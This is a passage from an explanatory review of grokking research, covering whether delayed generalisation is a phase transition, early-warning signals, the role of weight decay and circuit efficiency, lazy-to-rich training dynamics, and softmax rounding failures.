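The answer in modular addition is a single token, so accuracy doesn't involve multiplying probabilities across tokens. Accuracy does depend on which answer has the highest probability, and this threshold could make gradual improvement look sudden. But held-out loss, a continuous metric with no threshold, also dropped suddenly during cleanup in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues.

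Restricted and excluded loss began to change thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped, so the objection is right that the jump doesn't mark the moment when the algorithm appears. But it is wrong to treat the jump as only a scoring effect, because the network's predictions on unseen sums improve quickly at that point.

Studies of language models have also found abrupt changes that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve only once the training loss fell below a threshold, even when measured by the probability of the right option. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that thresholds in a metric can create illusory jumps, but reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous internal measures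 too.

### Is it a phase transition?

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In physics, a phase transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover stays rounded at every size. A steep curve from one system is not enough to tell them apart, because any finite system changes over a range of conditions. Physicists instead compare systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

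In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to modular addition. They used the modulus p as the system size and varied the share of the addition table in the training set. To measure structure, they divided the variation in the network's internal representations across held-out sums along the five strongest directions by the variation along all the others. The logarithm of this ratio is high when the representations concentrate in a few directions.

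Their main experiment covered 13 primes and 10 training shares, with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition. A second experiment added 3,300 runs near the suspected transition, with six primes up to 397. They report three signs of a transition:

- The change from low to high concentration became steeper as p grew.
- They computed a standard statistic, the Binder cumulant, from the spread of results across random starts. At a true transition, its curves for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near a training share of 39% in the main experiment and 42% in the second.
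- The largest spread across random starts kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fits, and by 16.8 points in the second experiment.

This is good evidence against one simple form of smooth crossover, but it comes from a limited range of sizes and a single network width. It also doesn't establish the type of transition. At the two largest primes, the Binder statistic turned negative, which suggests an abrupt transition like freezing. But an abrupt transition should also split the runs into two distinct groups near the boundary, and Bi and colleagues found only one group.

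They measured networks at the end of training, so their results show how the final network changes with the amount of data, not how fast one network changes over time. A sharp boundary between training shares is therefore compatible with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues observed within a run.

### What is still changing when accuracy jumps

Whether structure seems to form before or after the jump depends on what researchers measure. The effective rank of the embeddings keeps falling after the jump, so measuring it at the jump can be misleading. Truong held the weight norm of networks without attention at different levels. At two neighbouring levels, the effective rank was about 46 and 48 when accuracy rose. After much longer training, one network was still at about 42, while the other had fallen to about 12. The network that stayed at 42 had only partly generalised,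 but this difference was not detectable from the ranks at the jump.

The size of the lag depends on the network's design. A transformer without LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a network, had completed 87% of its compression by the time accuracy jumped. When Truong added LayerNorm and changed nothing else, the network had completed 25% by that point.

Other features settle earlier. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well the Fourier parts of the circuit are synchronised reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump. The two results are compatible because a circuit can start working before it takes its most compact form. Truong also warns that even a long run may not be conclusive, since in some networks the rank levelled off after the jump and then collapsed again much later.

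### Can the jump be predicted?

If the change starts during the plateau, it may be detectable before accuracy rises. A useful warning signal must appear early and must not appear in runs that will never generalise. Many studies test only whether the signal appears early.

In one of the first proposals, described by Bertolotti and Cazzola, Notsawo and colleagues found that networks that later generalise often show rapid oscillations in loss and accuracy. They used these oscillations to predict which runs would succeed.

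Xu (2026) proposed a signal called the commutator defect in the single-author preprint *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. It measures how much the resulting weights differ between training on batch A then batch B and training on B then A, relative to the size of the two steps. If the loss surface is locally flat, the order makes no difference. A large defect shows that the surface has become strongly curved.

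Xu tested the signal on two tasks. One was SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the other was tracking the nesting depth of brackets. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the signal preceded the rise in 11 of them. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and the signal came first in all 15. Across the 11 SCAN runs, Xu fitted the formula

warning time = 0.149 × (step of generalisation)^1.18

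The formula can't hold for slow runs. For generalisation at step 115,000, about the slowest in the experiment, it puts the warning roughly 140,000 steps earlier, before training began. A more serious problem is that only one run on each task failed to generalise, which is far too few to estimate how often the signal gives false alarms. Deliberately increasing the defect made generalisation come about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on the bracket task, so the signal may be connected to the cause, but it had no effect on modular arithmetic.

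*ILDR* (2026) raises an alarm when a geometric measure on held-out examples exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The warning time runs from the alarm to the step at which held-out accuracy passes 95%, so it is defined only for runs that generalise. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), by contrast, tries to distinguish grokking runs from others, using a pool of 41 runs. It separates grokking from early generalisation with a cutoff chosen after seeing the results. The cutoff falls between runs with weight decay of 1, which generalised after about 3,400 steps on average, and runs with weight decay of 2, which took about 1,500. A detector could therefore distinguish these two groups just by detecting the effect of weight decay.

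The most demanding test comes from another single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe scored warning signals on 466 grokking runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalised. On handwritten digits, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. When Howe changed the training method, for example by holding the weight norm fixed, the combination no longer gave a warning. A simpler probe of the network's internal content still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

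On modular arithmetic, no signal met the 5% limit. The test included runs that had the complete structure but failed to generalise for another reason, and these runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs because it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training method. Current signals can show that a network is changing, but on arithmetic they don't reliably show whether it will generalise.

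Howe had more success predicting when small language models would form induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. A simpler head, which attends to the previous token, forms first. In 30 runs, its appearance predicted when each network would learn to copy, with a median warning of 975 steps, and it gave no false alarms in 15 runs designed to prevent copying. Howe then built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. There, the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where copying could not develop. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in copying.

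## How can weight decay replace memorised answers with a rule?

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives the change from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm. But decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so it isn't obvious how decay could replace one way of answering with another. The simplest case to study is linear regression with more weights than training examples, where a short calculation gives the length of the delay.

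### The part of the weights that the data never correct

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the model has two weights, the true rule is to add the two inputs, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. A model with weights (4, −2) gets this example right, since 4 − 2 = 2. But it gives 6 for the unseen inputs (1, −1), when the right answer is 0.

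The weights (4, −2) are the true weights, (1, 1), plus three times (1, −1). The extra part adds 3 to the training answer and subtracts 3 again, so its size doesn't affect the training error and the gradient never changes it. If the random starting weights contain such a part, only weight decay can remove it.

This happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so n examples can move the weights in at most n directions. With m weights, at least m − n directions remain untouched. Let u be the part of the weights in those directions, η the learning rate and λ the decay setting in the software, so that each step removes the fraction ηλ of every weight. (The formula from Loshchilov and Hutter used λ for the whole fraction.) Then

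u after one step = (1 − ηλ) × u

u after t steps = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting value ≈ exp(−ηλt) × starting value

The error that u causes on a new input is proportional to u, so the squared error from this part falls as exp(−2ηλt). It falls a hundredfold by the time 2ηλt reaches ln 100, about 4.6. With η = 0.001, this takes about 2,300 steps if λ = 1 and about 23,000 if λ = 0.1. In the example, the answer to (1, −1) would by then have dropped from 6 to 0.6.

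How fast the training error falls depends mainly on the data. In the example, the gradient removes a fraction 2η of this error at each step, so without decay the squared training error falls a hundredfold in about 1,150 steps. Weakening the decay hardly changes the number of steps but delays generalisation in proportion.

Decay can't supply information that the examples lack. If the true weights were (2, 0), they would fit the training example equally well, but decay would still lead the model towards equal weights, and it would answer 0 instead of 2 for the input (1, −1). The long wait isn't needed to find the solution either. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero has no untouched part to remove, so it reaches the same solution without decay.

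Xu and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about ridge regression. They assume that the model can represent the target exactly, that it has many more weights than examples, that there are enough examples for the size of the target's weights, and that decay is weak. Under these conditions, with high probability:

- The training error falls below any chosen level within a time that, in their bound, doesn't depend on λ.
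- The error on new inputs stays high until at least a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).
- The error on new inputs eventually falls below the chosen level too.

Weakening the decay can therefore make the delay as long as desired. Larger starting weights also lengthen it, but only logarithmically. By their formula, with 1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the error on new inputs can't fall below 0.01 before about step 12,000. With λ ten times smaller, the limit is about step 120,000. Their simulations followed the predicted trends.

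Xu and colleagues also tested neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. In one experiment, they kept the hidden layer fixed at random values and trained only the output weights, which is still linear regression on the neurons' outputs. In another, they trained both layers, and the delay responded to decay, data, width and starting weights in much the same way as in the linear model. But the target in that experiment was the zero function, which outputs 0 for every input, so the network had no rule to discover and only had to lose its random starting behaviour. The experiment supports the account of how decay removes what the data do not constrain, but not an account of how a network acquires new features. Xu and colleagues leave a proof for that case as an open problem.

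### Why a rule can be cheaper than memory

Unlike the untouched part of a linear model, memorised answers lower the training loss, so the gradient sustains them. Weight decay can replace them only if something else lowers the training loss with smaller weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a general rule does exactly this. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. The replacement then works as follows:

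1. The network memorises its training examples, because the memorising circuit is quicker to learn.
2. The training loss can still fall, since cross-entropy rewards higher confidence in answers that are already right. The gradient therefore pushes the scores up, which takes larger weights, while decay pulls the weights down.
3. A second circuit, which follows the rule, slowly develops. It raises the scores of the same right answers with less weight norm.
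4. The loss and the decay penalty together fall if the rule circuit grows and the memorising circuit shrinks. Accuracy on unseen examples rises as a by-product.

To check that these ingredients are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two lookup tables. One gives the right answer to every example, while the other is right on the training examples but gives wrong answers with high confidence on the rest. Training adjusts only how much each table contributes to the output, and the experimenters set how much weight norm each table requires and how quickly its contribution can grow.

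| Table with the right answers everywhere | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Cheaper and slower to learn | falls long after the training loss |
| More expensive and slower to learn | stays high |
| Cheaper and equally quick to learn | falls together with the training loss |

Only the first combination produces grokking. In that run, the correct table began to grow substantially around step 2,500 and then displaced the other table, while the total norm fell. But the simulation starts with both tables complete, so it explains how training could switch to a rule, not how a network builds one. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the rule circuit develops more slowly in real networks.

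### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues derive the rule's advantage in weight norm from what happens when the training set gains one example. If the network already answers the new example correctly, its weights don't need to change. If it doesn't, it has to store another answer, which takes additional weight norm. A rule therefore needs the same weight norm for any number of examples, while memorising needs more with nearly every new one.

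Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule needs 1,000 units of norm and each memorised answer needs one. Memorising needs less norm than the rule for 500 examples and more for 2,000. The two need the same amount at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay favours memorising, and no amount of further training should produce the rule. According to the theory, the strength of the decay doesn't change the critical size, because that size depends only on which circuit needs less norm.

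Varma and colleagues measured how large a norm memorising and rule-based networks need to produce scores of a given size. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they gave the training examples random answers, which no rule can predict. To get networks that relied almost entirely on the rule, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the waves of the rotation algorithm. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the rule-based networks needed about the same norm throughout.

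The weight norm also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the lowest norms among memorising networks were below those of some networks that used the rule, so the critical training-set size is better thought of as a range than as one number for the task. The measurement also relies on the assumption that memorising random answers takes about the same weight norm as memorising the real sums, which Varma and colleagues didn't test separately.

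### Losing the rule again

The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose the rule if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising those examples takes smaller weights than applying the rule. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking".

In one experiment, networks were trained on the complete addition table until accuracy was 100%, then on only a small part of it. When that part was large enough, the networks kept answering the removed sums correctly. Below a certain size, accuracy on those sums dropped sharply to near zero. Accuracy varied with the size of the part in almost the same way at different weight decay strengths, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared on other tasks.

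This is the best evidence that the relative weight penalties of memorising and using the rule matter. The network abandoned the rule even though every remaining example obeyed it and the network already answered them all correctly. The idea that rules are merely slow to find could explain why a network learns a rule late, but not why it would abandon one it already has.

The evidence is weaker for a second prediction, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". When the two circuits need a similar weight norm to produce the same outputs, training might settle on a mixture of both, so that accuracy rises late but only part of the way. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, because the network might instead end up using only one circuit.

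Varma and colleagues looked for a stable balance between memorised answers and the rule in 200 runs, with ten random starts at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, about 12% to 16% of the table. At least six runs ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, and their main example levelled off at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before they generalised fully. The researchers expect many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, those runs were slow transitions rather than stable balances.

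### Two groups of neurons

If norm moves from one circuit to another, some weights should grow while most shrink. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports this pattern in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that learned sparse parity from 1,000 examples. Each input had 40 values, three of which determined the answer.

At each point in training, researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and counted how few they could keep without changing any prediction. This number was large while the network was memorising, but fell by orders of magnitude as it began to generalise. It ended at 6 in three runs and 8 in the other two.

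Merrill and colleagues then traced the surviving neurons back through training. The average norm of these neurons was similar to that of the others until shortly before the jump in accuracy, when it began to grow rapidly. The other neurons slowly shrank. After the jump, the small group of surviving neurons alone reproduced the network's answers on test data, while the larger group of other neurons reproduced them less well than before.

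A network can compute the parity of three values with eight neurons, one for each combination, and Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six. They suggest that the trained networks use something similar, but the matching neuron count is weak evidence by itself. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

Their experiments also show that the early network does more than memorise. In a transformer trained on modular addition, held-out accuracy was already above chance before grokking. It matched the share of unseen sums that the network could answer by swapping the inputs, for example by using a memorised 3 + 5 to answer 5 + 3. In division, where order matters, held-out accuracy was not above chance before grokking. This complicates the circuit-efficiency account, which assumes there are no circuits between pure memorisation and the full rule,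 because a network that can swap the inputs but can't yet add falls between the two.

### Training and test loss at different weight norms

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the delay by the size of the whole network's weights instead of the weight norm that each of two circuits needs. They trained the network as well as possible at each of several fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and recorded the training and test losses.

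The training loss traced an L. It was high at small norms, where the network couldn't fit the data, and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss traced a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still be far from the region where it generalises. The training loss gives it almost no gradient towards that region, so decay has to do the work. If the norm starts at w₀ and the network generalises well at w_c, then

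number of steps ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / (ηλ)

If the norm has to halve, this gives about 690 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and about 6,900 steps with the same η and λ = 0.1. The calculation resembles the one for the linear model, but it uses a drop in the norm of all the weights as a proxy for the removal of the untouched part.

Liu and colleagues used this explanation to create a delay on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits that networks usually fit and generalise on at about the same time. They reduced the training set to 1,000 images and multiplied the random starting weights by a constant, which was 9 in one set of runs. The network then fitted the images quickly, but its accuracy on new ones improved much later. For λ between about 0.1 and 1, the delay was inversely proportional to λ. A similar change produced a weaker delay on film reviews. A network whose starting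 weights were multiplied by 6 fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps.

These experiments show that oversized starting weights can delay generalisation on ordinary data. They don't show that the long wait gives the network structure it would otherwise lack, since a network with normal starting weights generalises on the digits without the delay. Liu and colleagues call the set-up "a bit artificial" and note that it doesn't explain why networks with normal starting weights grok on arithmetic.

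They suggest that the difference comes from how the network represents its inputs. Raw images of digits are already a usable representation. In arithmetic tasks, the numbers begin as random vectors, and a network needs large weights to fit sums of random vectors. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose while the network memorised, peaked during the plateau, and then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. So a network that starts with weights of normal size ends up with oversized weights after memorising.

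Liu and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer with its starting weights reduced to 0.8 times their usual size and its weight norm held at that level throughout. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together, which is strong evidence that a large norm contributes to the delay in this set-up. The network also learned to add without any fall in its norm, so the shrinking isn't itself what creates the algorithm.

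### A formula for the delay

A 2026 preprint extends this reasoning to a general law. According to Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay is, up to a constant factor,

(1 / γ) × ln(squared norm at memorisation / squared norm after generalisation)

where γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step. The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near its memorising solution, that the training gradient vanishes there, and that the generalising solution has a smaller norm. The training method must also be able to memorise in the first place. At λ = 1, plain gradient descent failed to do so because decay shrank the weights almost to zero, while AdamW succeeded. The paper's sufficient condition for near-linear behaviour calls for a network far wider than the 128 units used in the experiments, so the case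 for the law there rests on measurement.

Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the squared norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly between memorisation and generalisation. The delay also shortened roughly as 1/λ when λ rose from 0.1 to 1, although few or no runs outside that range generalised in the steps allowed. Across seven moduli, the correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91. The averages show how large the remaining errors are:

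| Task | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm after generalisation | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 9,622 | 394 | about 2,050 | 3,320 |

Putting the paper's averages into its formula gives the prediction for multiplication. The law puts these four cases in the right order but understates the differences. Between moduli 53 and 127, for example, the predicted delay falls by a factor of 1.7 and the measured one by 3.6. Truong and colleagues attribute the larger norm for multiplication to its richer structure. This explanation is doubtful because, apart from products with zero, multiplication is addition with the labels shuffled.

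In the addition runs, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of about 0.002 per step, because it multiplies every weight by 0.999 and therefore the squared norm by 0.999². The observed rate was slower, about 0.0014 per step, as one would expect if the gradient sustains some of the weights. Truong and colleagues instead conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by 41%, because they compare the observed rate with ηλ = 0.001, which is the rate for the weights rather than their squares.

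The paper also offers a method for predicting, at the moment of memorisation, how long the delay will be. Across 60 runs with identical settings, its predictions were off by 34.6% on average and were nearly always too long. The actual delays varied by only about 19% from run to run, so guessing the average of a few earlier runs could have been more accurate. The method could be more useful when the settings change, but the table gives reason for caution there too.

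Fifteen runs on sparse parity had no delay, and their norm was larger at the end than at memorisation. Truong and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. Merrill and colleagues did find a delay on sparse parity, using a different training method and much weaker decay, so whether a delay occurs depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

### Which claims survive without decay

Networks can also grok without weight decay, as in the division run from Power and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the normal size and no weight decay. The test loss fell sharply only around step 10,000. The norm doesn't always fall when a network groks. Merrill and colleagues cite work by Thilak and colleagues in which the norm of a network's last layer grew around the time the network generalised.

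These cases show that a delay does not require decay or a shrinking norm. Truong and colleagues state a theorem that the norm must be larger at memorisation than after generalisation, but only for training with decay. Their proof also assumes that held-out loss stays high while the norm is above its final level. Liu and colleagues held a transformer's norm fixed, and its accuracy still rose.

The theorem by Xu and colleagues is unaffected, because it concerns a model in which only decay can remove the untouched part of the weights. The delay in the linear model from Levi and colleagues has a different source. That model has more examples than inputs, so the data eventually correct every weight.

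Circuit efficiency is still a viable explanation of what happens when decay is present, and ungrokking is hard to explain without something like it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour circuits with a small norm. Decay would then strengthen an existing tendency, which would explain why weaker decay lengthens the delay without making it infinite. Liu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, because their digit networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than the 1/λ rule predicts. Neither team measured this tendency separately.

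*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that grokking also depends on penalties that act on something other than weight norm, by favouring fewer connections or a simpler internal structure (low rank). As Xu and colleagues describe that work, training first reduces the loss and then slowly reduces the penalty, over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). A weak penalty can eventually give better generalisation but takes longer to act. The solution the network reaches then depends on whether the penalty suits the task, just as decay helped in the two-weight example only because the true weights were equal.

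## Why can generalisation be delayed without weight decay?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Its held-out accuracy rose late, while its weight norm grew. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked even with a penalty that pushed the weights towards larger norms. Shrinking weights can't explain the delay in these runs. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network first fits its training data with the features it started with, and learns better ones only later.

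### Lazy and rich training

If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, a first-order expansion approximates the network's output for an input x:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of training. In this approximation, the gradient depends on the input but not on the current weights, so its entries are fixed features. Training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output, which makes the network a linear model. Training is called lazy while the approximation holds, and rich once the features change.

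The scale of the output affects how long training stays lazy. Suppose a network has one weight w, which starts at 1, and outputs α(w² − 1), where α is the output scale. If the right output is 1 and α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to the weight grows by 41%. If α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%. At the larger scale, the network fits the data with almost the same feature it started with.

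A larger α also speeds up fitting, so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to make the output initially change at the same rate. The weights then move about α times more slowly. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports the matching result that training stays close to linear for a time proportional to α times the square root of the network's width.

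Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer network, Kumar and colleagues found that the amount of feature learning depends roughly on α times the square of the starting scale, so tripling the starting weights is like multiplying α by nine. This offers another explanation for the delay on handwritten digits in *Omnigrok*, where Liu and colleagues used oversized starting weights. When Kumar and colleagues kept those weights and lowered only α, the delay gradually disappeared.

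### When the starting features don't suit the task

Lazy training delays generalisation only if the starting features suit the task poorly. Kumar and colleagues studied this using a regression task with target ½(β·x)², where the input x consists of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction that the network must learn. The number of examples needed is proportional to D² for a model that keeps its starting features, but roughly proportional to D for a network that learns features. With an amount of data between these two, a lazy network can fit the training data without generalising, then generalise once its features change.

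Each hidden neuron in their network turns its input h into h + (ε/2)h². If ε is small, the starting features are mostly linear, which is little help with a quadratic target. The network first tried to fit the data with a linear function, and its held-out loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its neurons began to line up with β, and the held-out loss fell. The experiments varied three quantities:

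- **Training data.** With 50 examples, the network never generalised. With 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and held-out losses fell together.
- **Output scale.** A larger α lengthened the delay. With a very large α, the network kept its poor starting features and ended with a high held-out loss.
- **Starting features.** A smaller ε lengthened the delay but lowered the final held-out loss, because the network could no longer get by on its starting features.

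These runs used no weight decay, so the remaining training error had to drive the change in features. The training loss was low by then but not zero. If it had been zero, the gradient would also have been zero and the features would have stayed as they were.

The same setting also controls the delay in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues, which trains with weight decay. Lowering α to 0.15 almost removed the delay. At α = 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. This is good evidence that laziness can affect the delay in transformers. But the transformer still grokked even though its loss departed from the linear approximation early in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the transition from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism.

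A network can learn new features without losing the answers it memorised. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhiwei Xu and colleagues trained a network on two classes, with some training examples labelled wrongly. The network quickly memorised every label, while its accuracy on clean test examples was near chance. That accuracy later became nearly optimal, although the network still gave the wrong answers it had memorised on those training examples.

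A theorem also supports the lazy-to-rich account, but it does assume some weight decay. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small decay. Early training leads to a solution that overfits, and a different tendency later corrects it. Bertolotti and Cazzola give the length of the lazy period as proportional to

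ln(s) / λ

where s is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the decay setting. As in ridge regression, the time grows only logarithmically with the starting weights but without limit as λ approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't explain the runs without decay. The paper suggests that other tendencies of gradient descent could take over the role of decay, but that the transition may then be less sharp.

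### How the new features form

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives a more detailed account of what happens after the lazy period. The conference version appeared in 2026 as *Li2*. It covers networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, and divides training into three stages:

1. **Lazy learning.** The output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer starts as noise, then begins to carry information about the right answers.
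2. **Independent feature learning.** Each hidden neuron follows this gradient separately. Tian proves that the neuron climbs an "energy function", which measures how closely its outputs match the pattern of answers. The peaks of this function are the features that neurons can learn.
3. **Interactive feature learning.** Neurons with similar outputs push each other apart. Once the network has learned some of the features, the gradient favours the missing ones.

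Tian works out all the peaks for group tasks, such as modular addition, when the neurons square their inputs. For addition modulo an odd number, each peak is a wave of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues found the same waves in their transformer. The theorem explains why training would produce them, and why a set of neurons would come to cover several frequencies.

The theory also suggests why some networks need weight decay to grok and others don't. Once the output layer has fitted the data, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the decay setting. When the output layer starts with small weights, there is also a temporary signal early in training that doesn't depend on decay, and features can form without decay if this signal is strong enough. In Tian's own example, addition modulo 71 with 40% of the table for training, networks grokked with a decay setting of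 0.0002 but not with 0. Tian also confirmed Gromov's finding that a large initial learning rate can produce grokking without decay.

Tian's theorem on sample size shows that, for addition modulo M, the useful peaks remain with high probability when the training set is a random sample of on the order of M ln M of the table's M² equations. The required share of the table therefore falls roughly as ln M / M. Between M = 23 and M = 127, the share falls by a factor of about 3.6, although the number of equations rises by a factor of about 8.5. Tian's experiments follow this trend. The theorem gives the sample size only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't predict the exact critical dataset size for a particular table.

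With too little data, the energy function can also have peaks at which neurons memorise individual examples. Tian distinguishes this from the overfitting of the lazy stage, which happens before the hidden layer has learned anything. More training can end the lazy stage, but it does not push a neuron off a memorising peak. When trained on 20% of the table modulo 127, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned the waves, while those with a rate of 0.005 memorised the examples instead.

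The analysis of the peaks applies only to tasks with a group structure. Tian also doesn't derive how long the network takes to move from one stage to the next, so the theory explains which features form but not how long the delay lasts.

### Delays with fixed features

Generalisation can be delayed without feature learning, with or without weight decay. The linear model from Levi and colleagues shows such a delay, but the delay depends on counting a numerical output as correct if its error is small enough.

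*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports a delay in a linear classifier, where the threshold is part of the task. The classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The best boundary passes through the origin, so the ideal offset b is zero. Training uses plain gradient descent and a loss that keeps falling as confidence in the correct class rises.

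The training points closest to the boundary gradually come to dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these points than the other, they push b to a nonzero value, where it settles. The norm of w keeps growing, roughly as ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b| / ‖w‖, so it eventually shrinks, but only as 1/ln t. The distance takes until about step 1,000,000 to fall to half its value at step 1,000.

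Training accuracy can be perfect throughout this period because no training point lies close to the ideal boundary. Held-out points close to it can stay on the wrong side for a long time. According to Leon, Das and colleagues analysed a similar classifier and found that the delay appears when many test examples are close to the boundary, but not usually on standard test data. This mechanism therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the test set.

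Gning and Dohmatob found another source of delay in their model with one useful feature and many noise features. The weight on the useful feature is a product of two trainable numbers, so it grows slowly while both are small. The time it needs to grow is inversely proportional to the feature's strength, so a weak feature can cause a long delay even without weight decay. Weight decay can also prevent success. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a useful feature of strength 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model from ever reaching 95% held-out accuracy. With more noise features than examples, the model can fit the training data from noise alone, and its held-out accuracy stays at chance. In all these cases, the useful feature is already in the input, so the model only has to learn to rely on it.

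However, fixed features can't account for grokking on modular addition. Bertolotti and Cazzola report Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that networks in the lazy regime generalise on this task only if they train on nearly the whole table. The kernel method in *Emergence in non-neural models* is consistent with this because it also learns features, by repeatedly re-estimating which combinations of inputs matter and refitting the data.

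### When rounding errors stop learning

Without weight decay, many networks never generalise at all. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this failure to the way computers round numbers. The problem arises in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores z into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(zⱼ) over all answers j

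Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. For example, if the right answer scores 2 and the only other answer scores 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the scores lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. Prieto and colleagues call this "naïve loss minimization" and found that it dominates the updates after the network has fitted its training data. They argue that it delays generalisation, and that the scores eventually grow so large that learning stops.

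Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, illustrate the failure with scores of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is right. Standard software subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so the sum in the softmax is

1 + e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.00000003

Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds this sum to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero, and so does the computed gradient on the right answer's score, although the true gradient is about −0.00000003. Such a small gradient would still matter because the Adam optimiser rescales each gradient by its recent size. Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. With 32-bit numbers, it occurs once the right answer's score leads the combined wrong answers by about 16.6.

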